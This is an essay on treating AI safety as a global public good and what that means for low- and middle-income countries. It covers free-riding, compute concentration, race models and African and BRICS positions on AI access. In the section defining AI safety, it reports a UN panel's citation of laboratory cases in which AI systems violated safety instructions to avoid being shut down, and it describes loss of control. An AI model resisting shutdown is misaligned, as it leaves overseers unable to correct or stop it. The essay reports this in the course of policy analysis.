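# AI safety as a global public good: what it means for low- and middle-income countries

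## What a global public good is, and where frontier AI is built

A global public good is a benefit that reaches people in every country, including countries that did nothing to bring it about. A stable climate is the usual example. Since 2024, a number of scientists, policy researchers and United Nations advisers have also described AI safety, the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, as a global public good. The idea matters to low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) because, apart from China, hardly any of them builds the most capable AI systems, but all of them are affected by those systems. Researchers and governments disagree about whether poorer countries should help to provide safety, press for access to AI first, prepare for the risks themselves, or ask the builders to pay.

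### Rivalry, excludability and free-riding

Economists sort goods into four types, based on whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread. It is excludable if it is practical to keep out people who have not paid. The global examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, led by researchers at Oxford.

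| Type | Rival? | Excludable? | Everyday example | Global example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread | An oil reserve that crosses a border |
| Club good | No | Yes | A subscription television channel | A satellite network |
| Common-pool good | Yes | No | Firewood in an unfenced forest | Ocean fish stocks |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | Disease eradication |

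Smallpox shows why eradication belongs in the last row. Nobody has caught the disease naturally since 1977. A child born in Kenya today is protected without reducing a Norwegian child's protection, and no government could withdraw that protection from a country that had sat out the vaccination campaign. The means of eradication, however, can be other kinds of good. A dose of vaccine is a private good, and a patented vaccine recipe is a club good, because any number of factories could follow it but the owner can refuse them. Blomquist and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI, between the core good and the tools for providing it. A world without AI catastrophes can therefore be a public good even if a particular piece of safety work is not.

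Excludability can also change. Over-the-air television was a public good until broadcasters learned to scramble the signal.

Public goods tend to be undersupplied because of free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose ten villages on a river would all be safer behind one flood wall. Each village does best if the other nine pay, because the wall will protect it either way. If all ten reason like this, nobody builds the wall, although every village would gladly have paid a tenth of the price to have it. Within a country, the government can solve this problem with taxes. Nobody has that power over countries, as AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the long-run future of AI, pointed out. Companies have the same incentive to free-ride, because a developer that spends money on safety bears the whole cost and captures only part of the benefit.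 Some public goods can be provided despite free-riding. Defence against asteroids, for example, would be worth buying for a single rich country acting alone, and everyone else would get it free. Economists use "free-rider" without implying blame, so the term includes a country that contributes nothing because it has nothing to contribute.

### What the terms "frontier AI" and "AI safety" cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can do a wide variety of tasks, such as drafting a letter, writing software and answering a medical question. An agent plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser.

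The frontier of AI moves fast. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment by a 40-member scientific body that the General Assembly created in 2025. A model that led the field in January 2025 is no longer a frontier model. Many of the AI systems that do useful work in poorer countries were never frontier models. For example, software that looks for diabetic eye disease has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India, but it is not frontier AI because it does only one job.

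AI safety covers the research, testing, safeguards and rules meant to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control. In an accident, a clinic might act on an AI system's confident but wrong answer. Misuse includes a novice getting a model's help with fraud or a cyberattack. Loss of control means a system acts against the instructions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot reliably stop it. The United Nations panel cites laboratory cases in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

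Blomquist and colleagues define AI safety more broadly, counting systemic bias and violations of privacy among the harms that safety work should prevent. Bias and privacy depend heavily on local languages and laws, so including them makes safety look less like a single good that all countries share.

### The income groups, and the trouble with China

Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. Every July the Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per person, which is the income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad, divided by its population. The current groups apply from July 2026 to June 2027, the Bank's fiscal year 2027. The thresholds below come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The country classifications come from *World Bank Data Country Classifications July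 2026* (2026), which ACPE, an American accreditor of pharmacy schools, compiled from the Bank's data.

| Group | GNI per person in 2025 | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | $1,175 or less | Burundi, Chad, South Sudan |
| Lower-middle income | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya |
| Upper-middle income | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, China |
| High income | More than $14,375 | United States, United Kingdom |

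China is still a middle-income country. Its GNI per person was $14,230, according to Human Progress' *China nearly enters the World Bank's high income group*, which is $145, or about 1%, below the World Bank's high-income threshold. That income would have cleared the previous year's threshold of $13,935, according to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*. The Bank raises its thresholds each year for inflation, so China's income has to grow faster than the threshold, but China could cross it as early as July 2027. If it does, statistics about AI development in LMICs will fall sharply because they will no longer include China, even if the same AI development continues there.

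Smaller changes in measurement also move countries between income groups. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains why six countries moved up in July 2026. Jordan rose a group after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. The deciding factor for Togo was a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per head without adding to total income.

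The larger difficulty is that the category is so broad. It includes China, which builds some of the world's leading AI models, as well as Burundi, Chad and South Sudan, where most people have no electricity at home. An average across the category doesn't describe any country in it. For questions about who builds frontier AI, the term "poorer countries" is useful only if it excludes China. For questions about skills and institutions, India and Brazil need to be treated separately from the low-income countries. The World Bank groups countries by GNI per person alone and never meant the groups to measure technical capacity.

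### How few countries build frontier AI

Training and running large models takes compute, or processing power, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China hosted 15%, leaving about 10% for the rest of the world. Model production was nearly as concentrated in these two countries. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, so the two countries produced 88% of the total.

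*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the compute figures and also tracks ownership. Companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. A government that wanted to catch up using public money would have to increase performance faster than public projects have so far.

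The 90% figure covers only known clusters, and some owners may keep theirs secret. It also measures where machines are, not who controls them. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns...* (2026), a news report on the findings, says the United States "controls" about three-quarters of the power, where the panel wrote "located". American companies own data centres abroad, and a firm in Nairobi can rent time on a machine in Virginia, so ownership may be more geographically concentrated than the machines are, and use may be less so. The clusters also serve customers as well as train new models, so their total is a rough guide to who could build the next frontier system. These caveats seem unlikely to overturn the finding, because the separate count of models agrees closely with it.

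*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres with the compute for advanced AI development in only 32 countries. Even the two leaders do not own the whole supply chain. The European company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia dominates the production of those chips. The panel puts each company's share of its market at 80% or more.

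Most countries, rich or poor, do not build frontier AI. Japan, Germany and Britain share the last tenth of the compute with India, Brazil and all of Africa, while China, which does build frontier AI, is a middle-income country. The panel finds that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Poorer countries differ in having less money and fewer specialists to make up for not building them.

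### Where the phrase came from, and what people have meant by it

An early example is an August 2016 post by AI Impacts, which treated "friendly AI" as a global public good, meaning a machine far beyond human intelligence that is safe and works for the benefit of humanity. The post used the economist Scott Barrett's scheme, which sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the outcome. For a best-shot good, such as deflecting an asteroid, the largest single effort is enough. For a weakest-link good, such as eradicating a disease, the outcome depends on the country that does least. For a summation good, such as slowing climate change, it depends on everyone's combined effort. Other goods depend on mutual restraint, as when states refrain from using nuclear weapons.

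On this analysis, solving the technical problem of making the machine safe is a best-shot good, because one capable country might do it for everyone. Stopping the winner from keeping the benefits for itself requires mutual restraint, which is much harder to secure. The post assumed that governments would lead the work, but companies lead it today. The private sector produced 91% of notable models in 2025, so the incentives the post examined are only partly the ones that matter now.

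The phrase entered international discussion in 2024, when four groups used it within about three months to mean different things. The first, a group of Chinese government and academic institutions, released a working report titled *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Blomquist and colleagues interpret the public good in the report as the capability to govern AI, meaning knowledge of what works and practices that countries can learn from one another. Safety appears alongside reliability and fairness as one part of good governance.

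The best-known statement came from Venice that September. Scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". They wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and proof from developers that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. They also proposed funds for independent safety research that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. The text appears in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels). The good here is technical safety, which Blomquist and colleagues take to consist of safety protocols and verification methods. The signatories' stated reason was that the risks are global. That is a good argument for cooperation, but some remedies for a global danger may still be easy to withhold.

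Later that month, at the UN General Assembly, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of AI. Blomquist and colleagues say both that the declaration treats scientific knowledge about AI's capabilities and risks as a public good and that it treats AI itself as one. The second is a much larger claim, because companies sell access to AI and can refuse it. *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI published the same month, applies the term "public good" to pooled scientific knowledge in the passage where it uses it. Blomquist and colleagues interpret the whole report as also treating standards, institutional capacity and development infrastructure as public goods, and it does propose a capacity-building network and a global fund for AI.

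In their own paper, published in March 2025, they argue for treating safety itself as the good, but they also set out seven possible framings without choosing among them. The choice affects how much a poorer country has to do for itself. If the good is a world in which frontier systems do not fail catastrophically, the country benefits without doing anything, provided that the builders prevent such failures. If the good is scientific knowledge, publication makes it free to read, but a ministry still needs people who can understand it and apply it to the systems in use at home. Governance capacity requires the most work, because other governments can share what they have learned, but each country has to hire and pay its own regulators.

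## The case that AI safety is a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues make the fullest argument for treating safety itself as the public good. They argue that the world gets too little safety work because its benefits spread far beyond the company or government that pays for it.

### Benefits that spread, costs that stay

Part of the benefit spreads as knowledge. If one laboratory finds a way to see what happens inside a model (interpretability) or to make a model harder to trick (robustness), other developers can read about the method and use it. Patents and secrecy can delay this, but AI researchers have usually put their papers online for free and shared much of their code. Blomquist and colleagues expect safety findings to influence the whole field eventually. Some of those findings also make models more powerful, however, which gives a developer a reason to keep them secret.

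AI safety work also benefits many countries at once by preventing harm. Suppose an AI agent has a fault that would lead it to break into software used by banks in thirty countries. A developer that catches the fault before release protects all thirty and can't limit that protection to the countries that paid for it.

The developer bears the cost of safety testing. If it holds a model back for three months to test it, it loses three months of sales. Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by 29 national governments. Many of these harms fall on third parties, such as people depicted without their consent in intimate images made with AI.

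Safety research is especially easy to underfund. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because it has large upfront costs and its results also benefit others. Public grants are the standard remedy. A more unusual remedy would be a law requiring AI companies to insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which would in effect commit them to a joint research venture.

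This reasoning doesn't apply to all safety work. A company has its own reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, and competitors sometimes share safety work willingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which collaborate on aviation safety because it gives neither much of an advantage over the other. Companies are most likely to do too little safety work when the people who need protection aren't their customers, or when the work would help a rival.

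### The technical, knowledge and institutional layers

Blomquist and colleagues find public goods at three levels. The technical level consists of safe and reliable systems and the tests and protocols that help make them so. Anyone can copy an open-source test without using it up. Unlike clean air, these goods need somebody to build and maintain them.

The knowledge layer is the scientific understanding of AI, which becomes more useful as more people contribute to it. Most of the experts who can develop and apply it work in a few institutions and regions. The institutional layer includes rules, procedures and plans for responding to incidents. One ministry can copy another's plan, but a specialist advising Ghana this month isn't available to Peru.

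Blomquist and colleagues also think that a global public good can develop from national ones. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania led to safety improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards, and aviation and food safety developed in a similar way. This is encouraging for poorer countries, because their regulators can start work without waiting for a treaty. The precedent is less reassuring about timing, because those industries learned from accidents that the world survived, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that adding safety measures after an advanced AI system is released will probably be far harder than building them in.

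### Who pays for the first unit of safety, and why nobody pays for the second

To say that the world has too little safety, we need a standard for the right amount. Economists use a condition that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1954. The supply of a public good is right when the marginal benefits of all parties, added together, equal the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A party's marginal benefit (MB) is what one more unit is worth to it, and the marginal cost (MC) is what that unit costs to produce. One unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so its total benefit is the sum of every party's MB. The world gains from another unit as long as that sum is larger than the MC.

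Suppose one large country and nine small ones would all be safer if somebody tested new models thoroughly, and each unit of testing costs 10.

| | Gain to the large country | Gain to the nine small countries | Total gain | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 12 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 30 | 10 | The large country, alone |
| Second unit | 8 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 26 | 10 | Nobody |

The large country buys the first unit because it gains 12 and pays 10. The small countries together gain 18 without paying. The second unit would be worth 26 to all ten countries combined, but nobody buys it because it costs 10 and would bring the large country only 8 and each small country only 2. The ten countries therefore miss a net gain of 16.

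The economist Mancur Olson called a group like this a "privileged group", meaning one in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay the whole cost alone. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains that inequality makes this more likely. If ten equal countries shared the first unit's benefit of 30, each would gain 3 and none of them would pay 10. But even a privileged group provides too little of the good, because the member that pays compares the cost with only its own gain.

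The large country in the example pays the entire cost of the first unit for 40% of the benefit. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He thought it might help explain why large countries pay disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

The United States and China are the obvious candidates for the large country in AI. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power acting alone might supply safety to the world, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its technological lead. Poorer countries would get some safety without paying for it, but they would have no say in what kind. A testing programme funded by the US government will probably test for threats to American hospitals before it tests for faults that appear only in Hausa or Bengali.

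The countries could fund the second unit by splitting its cost in proportion to what each gains from it, which is Olson's condition for reaching the right amount voluntarily. The large country would pay about 3.1 and each small one about 0.8, and all ten would gain more than they paid. But each small country would gain even more if the others covered its 0.8. The large country could threaten to stop buying the first unit, but it would hurt itself by doing so, so the small countries have little reason to believe the threat.

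Samuelson's condition can understate what is at stake for poorer countries, because it measures a benefit by what a party would give up to get it, and a country with little money can't give up much. A gain of 2 in the table might therefore mean that the country has little at stake, or that it has a lot at stake but little to spend. A world that met the condition exactly could still put too little weight on harms to poor people.

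### Best-shot, weakest-link and summation goods

In the example, a unit of testing had the same benefit no matter who supplied it. That is true of summation goods, but not of best-shot or weakest-link goods. The table shows what happens when one of three countries, with starting efforts of 8, 3 and 1, receives two extra units.

| | Efforts | Best-shot level | Weakest-link level | Summation level |
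|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8, 3, 1 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Two more units for the strongest | 10, 3, 1 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Two more units for the weakest | 8, 3, 3 | 8 | 3 | 14 |

Helping the weakest country triples the level of a weakest-link good but does nothing for a best-shot good. The same help for the strongest country would not raise the level of a weakest-link good, and for a summation good it makes no difference who gets the help. The strongest country could even raise the weakest-link level from 1 to 3 without any new spending by giving two of its own units to the weakest, which would change the three countries' efforts from 8, 3 and 1 to 6, 3 and 3. Foreign aid can therefore be in the donor's own interest when the good is a weakest-link one.

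*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) found that underprovision is less severe for weakest-link goods than for summation goods, and more severe for best-shot goods. In a weakest-link case, a country that cuts its effort lowers the level of the good for itself as well, and no other country can make up the difference. In a best-shot case, every country but one can leave the effort to that one. However, this result is about whether countries are willing to contribute, and a government that is willing but has no specialists may still be the weakest link.

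In Barrett's example, one rich country would pay for asteroid defence alone, but a country that funds safety research alone may stop early, as the large country did after one unit of testing. The cases differ because deflecting an asteroid has a clear end, which gives a country that starts every reason to finish, while safety research has no clear end.

### Matching the types to AI tasks

Barrett's full scheme has five types. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016), the AI Impacts post mentioned earlier, reproduces it along with Barrett's judgments about funding and enforcement, shown in the last two columns below.

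| Type | Example from another field | AI task | Do countries need to share the cost? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | Asteroid defence | A breakthrough in alignment | Only if they provide the good together | Not normally |
| Weakest-link | Securing nuclear materials | Preventing unsafe development in every jurisdiction | In some cases | Usually |
| Summation | Protecting the ozone layer | Incident reporting | Yes, with industrialised countries helping developing ones | Yes |
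| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing to build systems that nobody can control | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Standards for oil tankers | A common format for incident reports | No | No, but enough countries have to join |

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend it to have. Discovering how to do this is a best-shot task, because one team could make the breakthrough for everyone. But the method only helps if developers use it, and if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, getting every developer to adopt it is a weakest-link task. Funding the best laboratory would not get other developers to adopt the method.

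Incident reporting is closest to a sum, because each report of an AI failure adds to what everybody knows. But the first report of a new kind of failure adds more than the fiftieth report of a familiar one, so a country whose languages or uses of AI are unusual may contribute more than its size suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, says that reporting works only if it covers the actors and activities that create the hazard. Reports from hospitals, for example, would reveal little about what happens inside a frontier laboratory, however many there were.

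Money can't buy mutual restraint the way it buys research. Grace feared that states would race towards a superhuman machine, each expecting the winner to gain a large strategic advantage, and would skimp on safety to get there first. Such a race would also damage the best-shot good, since governments would probably make a serious attempt at the technical problem if they weren't racing.

Grace's model for restraint was the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945, even when a nuclear power was at war with a state that had no nuclear weapons. A country that broke the taboo would damage its reputation. A similar taboo might develop for AI if every state that could build such a machine understood the danger, perhaps with the help of a treaty among them. Most poorer countries would give up nothing under that treaty, but they would have very little power to bring it about.

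### Whether a country that builds no frontier AI is a link

The weakest-link argument, which makes everybody's safety depend on the least prepared, can overstate the role of poorer countries, because a country that can't train a frontier model can't train one unsafely. If the country at 1 in the earlier example of efforts of 8, 3 and 1 builds no frontier models, the safety of frontier development depends on the lower of the two builders' efforts, which is 3. Two extra units of effort from the non-builder leave safety at 3, while two extra units from the builder at 3 raise it to 5. Blomquist and colleagues accept that most of the risks may originate in a handful of countries, and calling every country a link can blur who is responsible for those risks.

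A country can still become a weak link by hosting AI developers. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Barrett's weakest-link problems include a precedent, the reflagging of ships, where an owner escapes one country's rules by registering a vessel in another. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of global AI governance, suggests that the strongest argument for a worldwide regime may be that a regime has to be worldwide to work, partly because bad actors can move or hide their location.

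This danger is currently limited for frontier training because few countries have the data centres for it. It is greater for finished models, which need much less computing power to run than to train. It could also grow as more governments compete to attract data centres, if some offer light regulation as an incentive.

Every country deploys AI, but only some failures in deployment cause harm abroad. If a clinic in Chad acts on a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, the harm stays in Chad, and better rules for clinics would be a national public good. If a criminal group runs AI agents from servers that no local authority inspects, the victims could be anywhere, so safety in other countries depends on that country's oversight. A government with few inspectors might reasonably deal with the clinics first, even though other countries would benefit more if it inspected the servers.

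Countries also depend on each other for incident response. A government that notices an attack early can warn others, but the attack may still spread through a country that has nobody to receive the warning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries' readiness for frontier risks, finds that high-income countries are better prepared overall, although technical evaluation and verification are relatively weak across the countries it assesses. Wide gaps between states' legal and institutional capacity also complicate insurance for cross-border harm, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for AI that operates across borders.

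Weaknesses in poorer countries can therefore endanger others through hosting, deployment and response, but hardly at all through frontier development. Helping these countries with the first three would make other countries safer too, but it would do very little about a catastrophe that began inside a leading AI laboratory.

### Underfunding or rivalry

Rivalry between states could be a bigger obstacle to AI safety than the shortage of spending that Samuelson's condition describes. Blomquist and colleagues describe this rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. A state that spends on safety fears that its competitor is spending on weapons or economic advantage instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but would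 like to keep their own lead.

Underfunding and a prisoner's dilemma need different solutions. If countries underfund safety because somebody else might pay, an agreement to share the cost solves the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country is reluctant to slow down because a rival might get ahead. A large safety fund wouldn't remove that fear, but a way to verify that both sides had slowed down might.

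Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the risk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. A player that goes ahead gains 1, and each project started causes expected damage of *r* to both players. If neither goes ahead, both get 0. The table shows one player's payoff in the other cases.

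| Damage *r* | Do two projects double the damage? | Both go ahead | Only this player goes ahead | Only the rival goes ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both go ahead, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither goes ahead |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Depends on trust |

If the damage doubles, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Going ahead is good for both players when *r* is below 1/2, and bad even for a player acting alone when *r* is above 1.

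The last row describes a danger that is no greater with two projects than with one. Each player prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to go ahead if the other goes ahead. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well do the same. Both would prefer a house without candles, and if they trusted each other, neither would have a reason to cheat on an agreement. When a second project adds no damage, these payoffs don't produce a prisoner's dilemma at any value of *r*.

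*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) also treats AI development as a dilemma of this kind on two conditions: racing must be each actor's better option whatever the others do, and universal restraint must still leave everybody better off. On Dasdan's rough index, governing transformative AI ranks as a worse coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons.

The length of a race can matter as well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe move earns more points in every round. Two players who always make that move would expect 68 points each if nothing went wrong, while two who always play safe would expect 59. But unsafe moves build up a risk of losing everything, and once that risk passes about 13%, the two unsafe players do worse than the two safe ones, though neither sees this in any single round.

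None of these games includes the countries that aren't racing. Suppose that nine bystander countries join Conitzer's game, suffer the same damage as the players and gain nothing. When *r* is 1/4, the two builders gain 1/2 each and each bystander loses 1/2, so the eleven countries together lose 3.5. The builders face no dilemma and have no reason of their own to stop, even though the race leaves the world as a whole worse off. This result depends on bystanders getting none of the benefits, and cheap medicines or software from the new systems could reverse it. When *r* is 3/2 and the damage doubles, the builders hold back for their own sake and the bystanders get safety without contributing, as the small countries did with the first unit of testing.

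So rivalry and underprovision can exist together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories and identifies three obstacles to slowing down, which are impatience, harm to others that a laboratory ignores, and the contest for the prize. The ignored harm is the public-good problem, and it would remain even if the contest ended. Poorer countries have little influence over the contest.

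Countries outside the AI race may have some influence over how dangerous the racing states believe it to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. If catastrophe looks bad enough compared with the prize, both pause out of self-interest. Between these cases, the leader pauses and the state behind races to catch up. Each outcome depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, so public evidence about the risks could change their choices without any transfer of money. Countries outside the race can help produce that evidence by reporting failures and taking part in international scientific assessments.

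## The case for putting access and development first

A country that isn't competing to develop AI can still benefit overall if the medical or teaching software that reaches it is worth more than the harm it suffers from AI. People who put access first expect such gains, and they think the main AI risk for a poorer country is missing out on them.

### Why delay costs more where services are missing

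A patient in Oslo who can't use a diagnostic AI system sees a doctor instead, but a patient in rural Chad may see nobody. Suppose doctors recognise an illness in 90 of every 100 patients who have it, an AI system recognises it in 75, and only 20 are diagnosed in a village with neither. Replacing the doctors with the system would leave 15 more cases undiagnosed, while bringing it to the village would catch 55 more. So even if a regulator is right to keep the system out of Norwegian hospitals, keeping it out of the village could be a mistake. The same reasoning applies to a pupil whose school has no mathematics teacher, or a farmer who can't borrow because no bank has a record of her. This reasoning assumes that the system works as well in the village as it did in testing, and that a local clinic can treat the patients it diagnoses.

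In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) warns that if AI made rich countries grow much faster, hundreds of millions of people could fall behind, and some would go hungry and die earlier than they had to. But Proenca expects the first wave of AI, which does mental work, to give poor countries a relatively small boost. Proenca expects most of the growth to come later, from robots, and to go to whoever owns them.

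People can accept that an AI catastrophe is possible and still argue for putting access first. A child without a teacher is losing something this year, while the harm that a frontier safety rule might prevent is uncertain. But even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could justify a delay. Suppose a year's delay costs a country 1% of one year's income, and a catastrophe would cost it fifty years' income. The delay is then worth accepting if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. If the delay costs 10% of a year's income, because people die while they wait, the threshold rises to 0.2 points. So the argument for access depends heavily on doubt that slowing down would make anyone much safer.

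### How safety measures can protect incumbents

A safety rule can unintentionally keep latecomers out because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $1 million audit adds 0.1% to a training budget of $1 billion, but it would take half the money of a Nairobi start-up that has raised $2 million. Rules written with frontier companies in mind would avoid most of this problem if they applied only above a certain level of capability, rather than to every developer.

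Even modest barriers can shut a country out of the market for computing power. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in AI compute among 85 countries to see whether developing countries with cheap electricity could sell it abroad in the form of computation. Production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices. Lokshin finds that modest regulatory, financing and trust barriers can cancel a cost advantage of this size. For example, if one country can supply for 85 what a competitor supplies for 100, extra costs of 18% remove its advantage.

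Lokshin concludes that weak institutional credibility holds these countries back. Credibility here includes stable regulation and data rules that a government can enforce, so the result doesn't favour weak regulation at home. An exporter that abolished its rules to save money might lose its customers.

An outsider can't easily tell whether an export control is a safety measure or a commercial one. A government that blocks sales of advanced chips may be trying to keep a dangerous capability from a military rival, but whatever its motive, the control also protects the lead of companies that already have the chips. A country that can't buy the technology has to rent it on the owner's terms. Ministers discussed unequal AI investment at the AIM Congress, an investment conference, in September 2026. Khan (2026), in *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations*, summed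 up their message as a call for joint action to avoid the "colonisation" of advanced technology.

### Who holds the view, and in what words

African governments made the broadest official statement of this case in Kigali on 4 April 2025. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published by AI Expo Africa, lists the African Union and 52 countries among its signatories. They promised AI education at all levels, open African datasets, regional data centres and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They also announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from public, private and philanthropic sources. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, gave the reason in his speech to the summit: "Africa can't afford to be left behind, once again playing catch up" (Focus Gaming News, *President Kagame tells Africa to embrace AI at global AI summit*, 2025).

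The signatories also supported safety measures. They cited the outcomes of the international AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, wrote that "safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm", and endorsed an African scientific panel to study risks as well as opportunities. But the safeguards they named cover areas such as privacy, transparency, rights and the environment. The declaration does not address loss of control or ask frontier developers to do anything.

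The BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, have claimed access to AI as a right. In a July 2025 declaration on AI governance, their leaders held that all countries have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever their stage of development (D’Auria, BRICS Brasil). Their New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026 was less specific, recognising "immense opportunities" in AI for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*).

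Some of the declaration's passages on trade and global institutions are closer to the argument about incumbents. In the English text, El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders ask for "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decisions. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), they condemn unilateral sanctions that violate international law, partly because sanctions deepen the digital divide. They also object to trade protectionism that uses the environment as a pretext. The leaders don't mention AI or chips in either complaint, but both complaints would apply to a chip control that used safety as a pretext.

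BRICS imperfectly represents countries that don't build frontier AI, because one of its members, China, does. A Chinese call for wider access may help Ethiopia and may also win customers for Chinese companies.

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Danish, who writes in a personal capacity and not for the member states, warns that without active policy most of these countries could be "locked into a dependent role", supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. They could also suffer more than their share of the harm. In Danish's view, governments expose people to known and unknown risks from AI if they act too quickly, but stifle innovation and fall behind if they act too slowly.

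Danish proposes a "smart mix" of broad rules for risks that cut across the economy, stricter rules for high-impact industries, and regular feedback on what works. The argument is about who should write the rules and for what purposes, and one could still reply that safety makes development possible.

### Building an AI industry or using AI

Access can mean owning data centres and training models or using what others have made, and the costs are very different. Danish cites a projection that countries will spend around $1.3 trillion by 2030 on "sovereign AI", which includes domestic data centres and locally trained models. The planned Africa AI Fund is less than 5% of that, or about $1.15 billion for each of the 52 countries if divided equally.

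*Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026), an article for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argues that most developing countries should not try to compete on spending. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, which leaves little money for industrial policy (state support for chosen industries). Governments also often measure the full cost of such policies poorly. Grigorian thinks these countries can still adopt AI if their governments govern better and make it easier for businesses to use the technology productively.

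The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly recommends "small AI", meaning affordable tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. A tool that identifies crop disease from a photograph would be an example.

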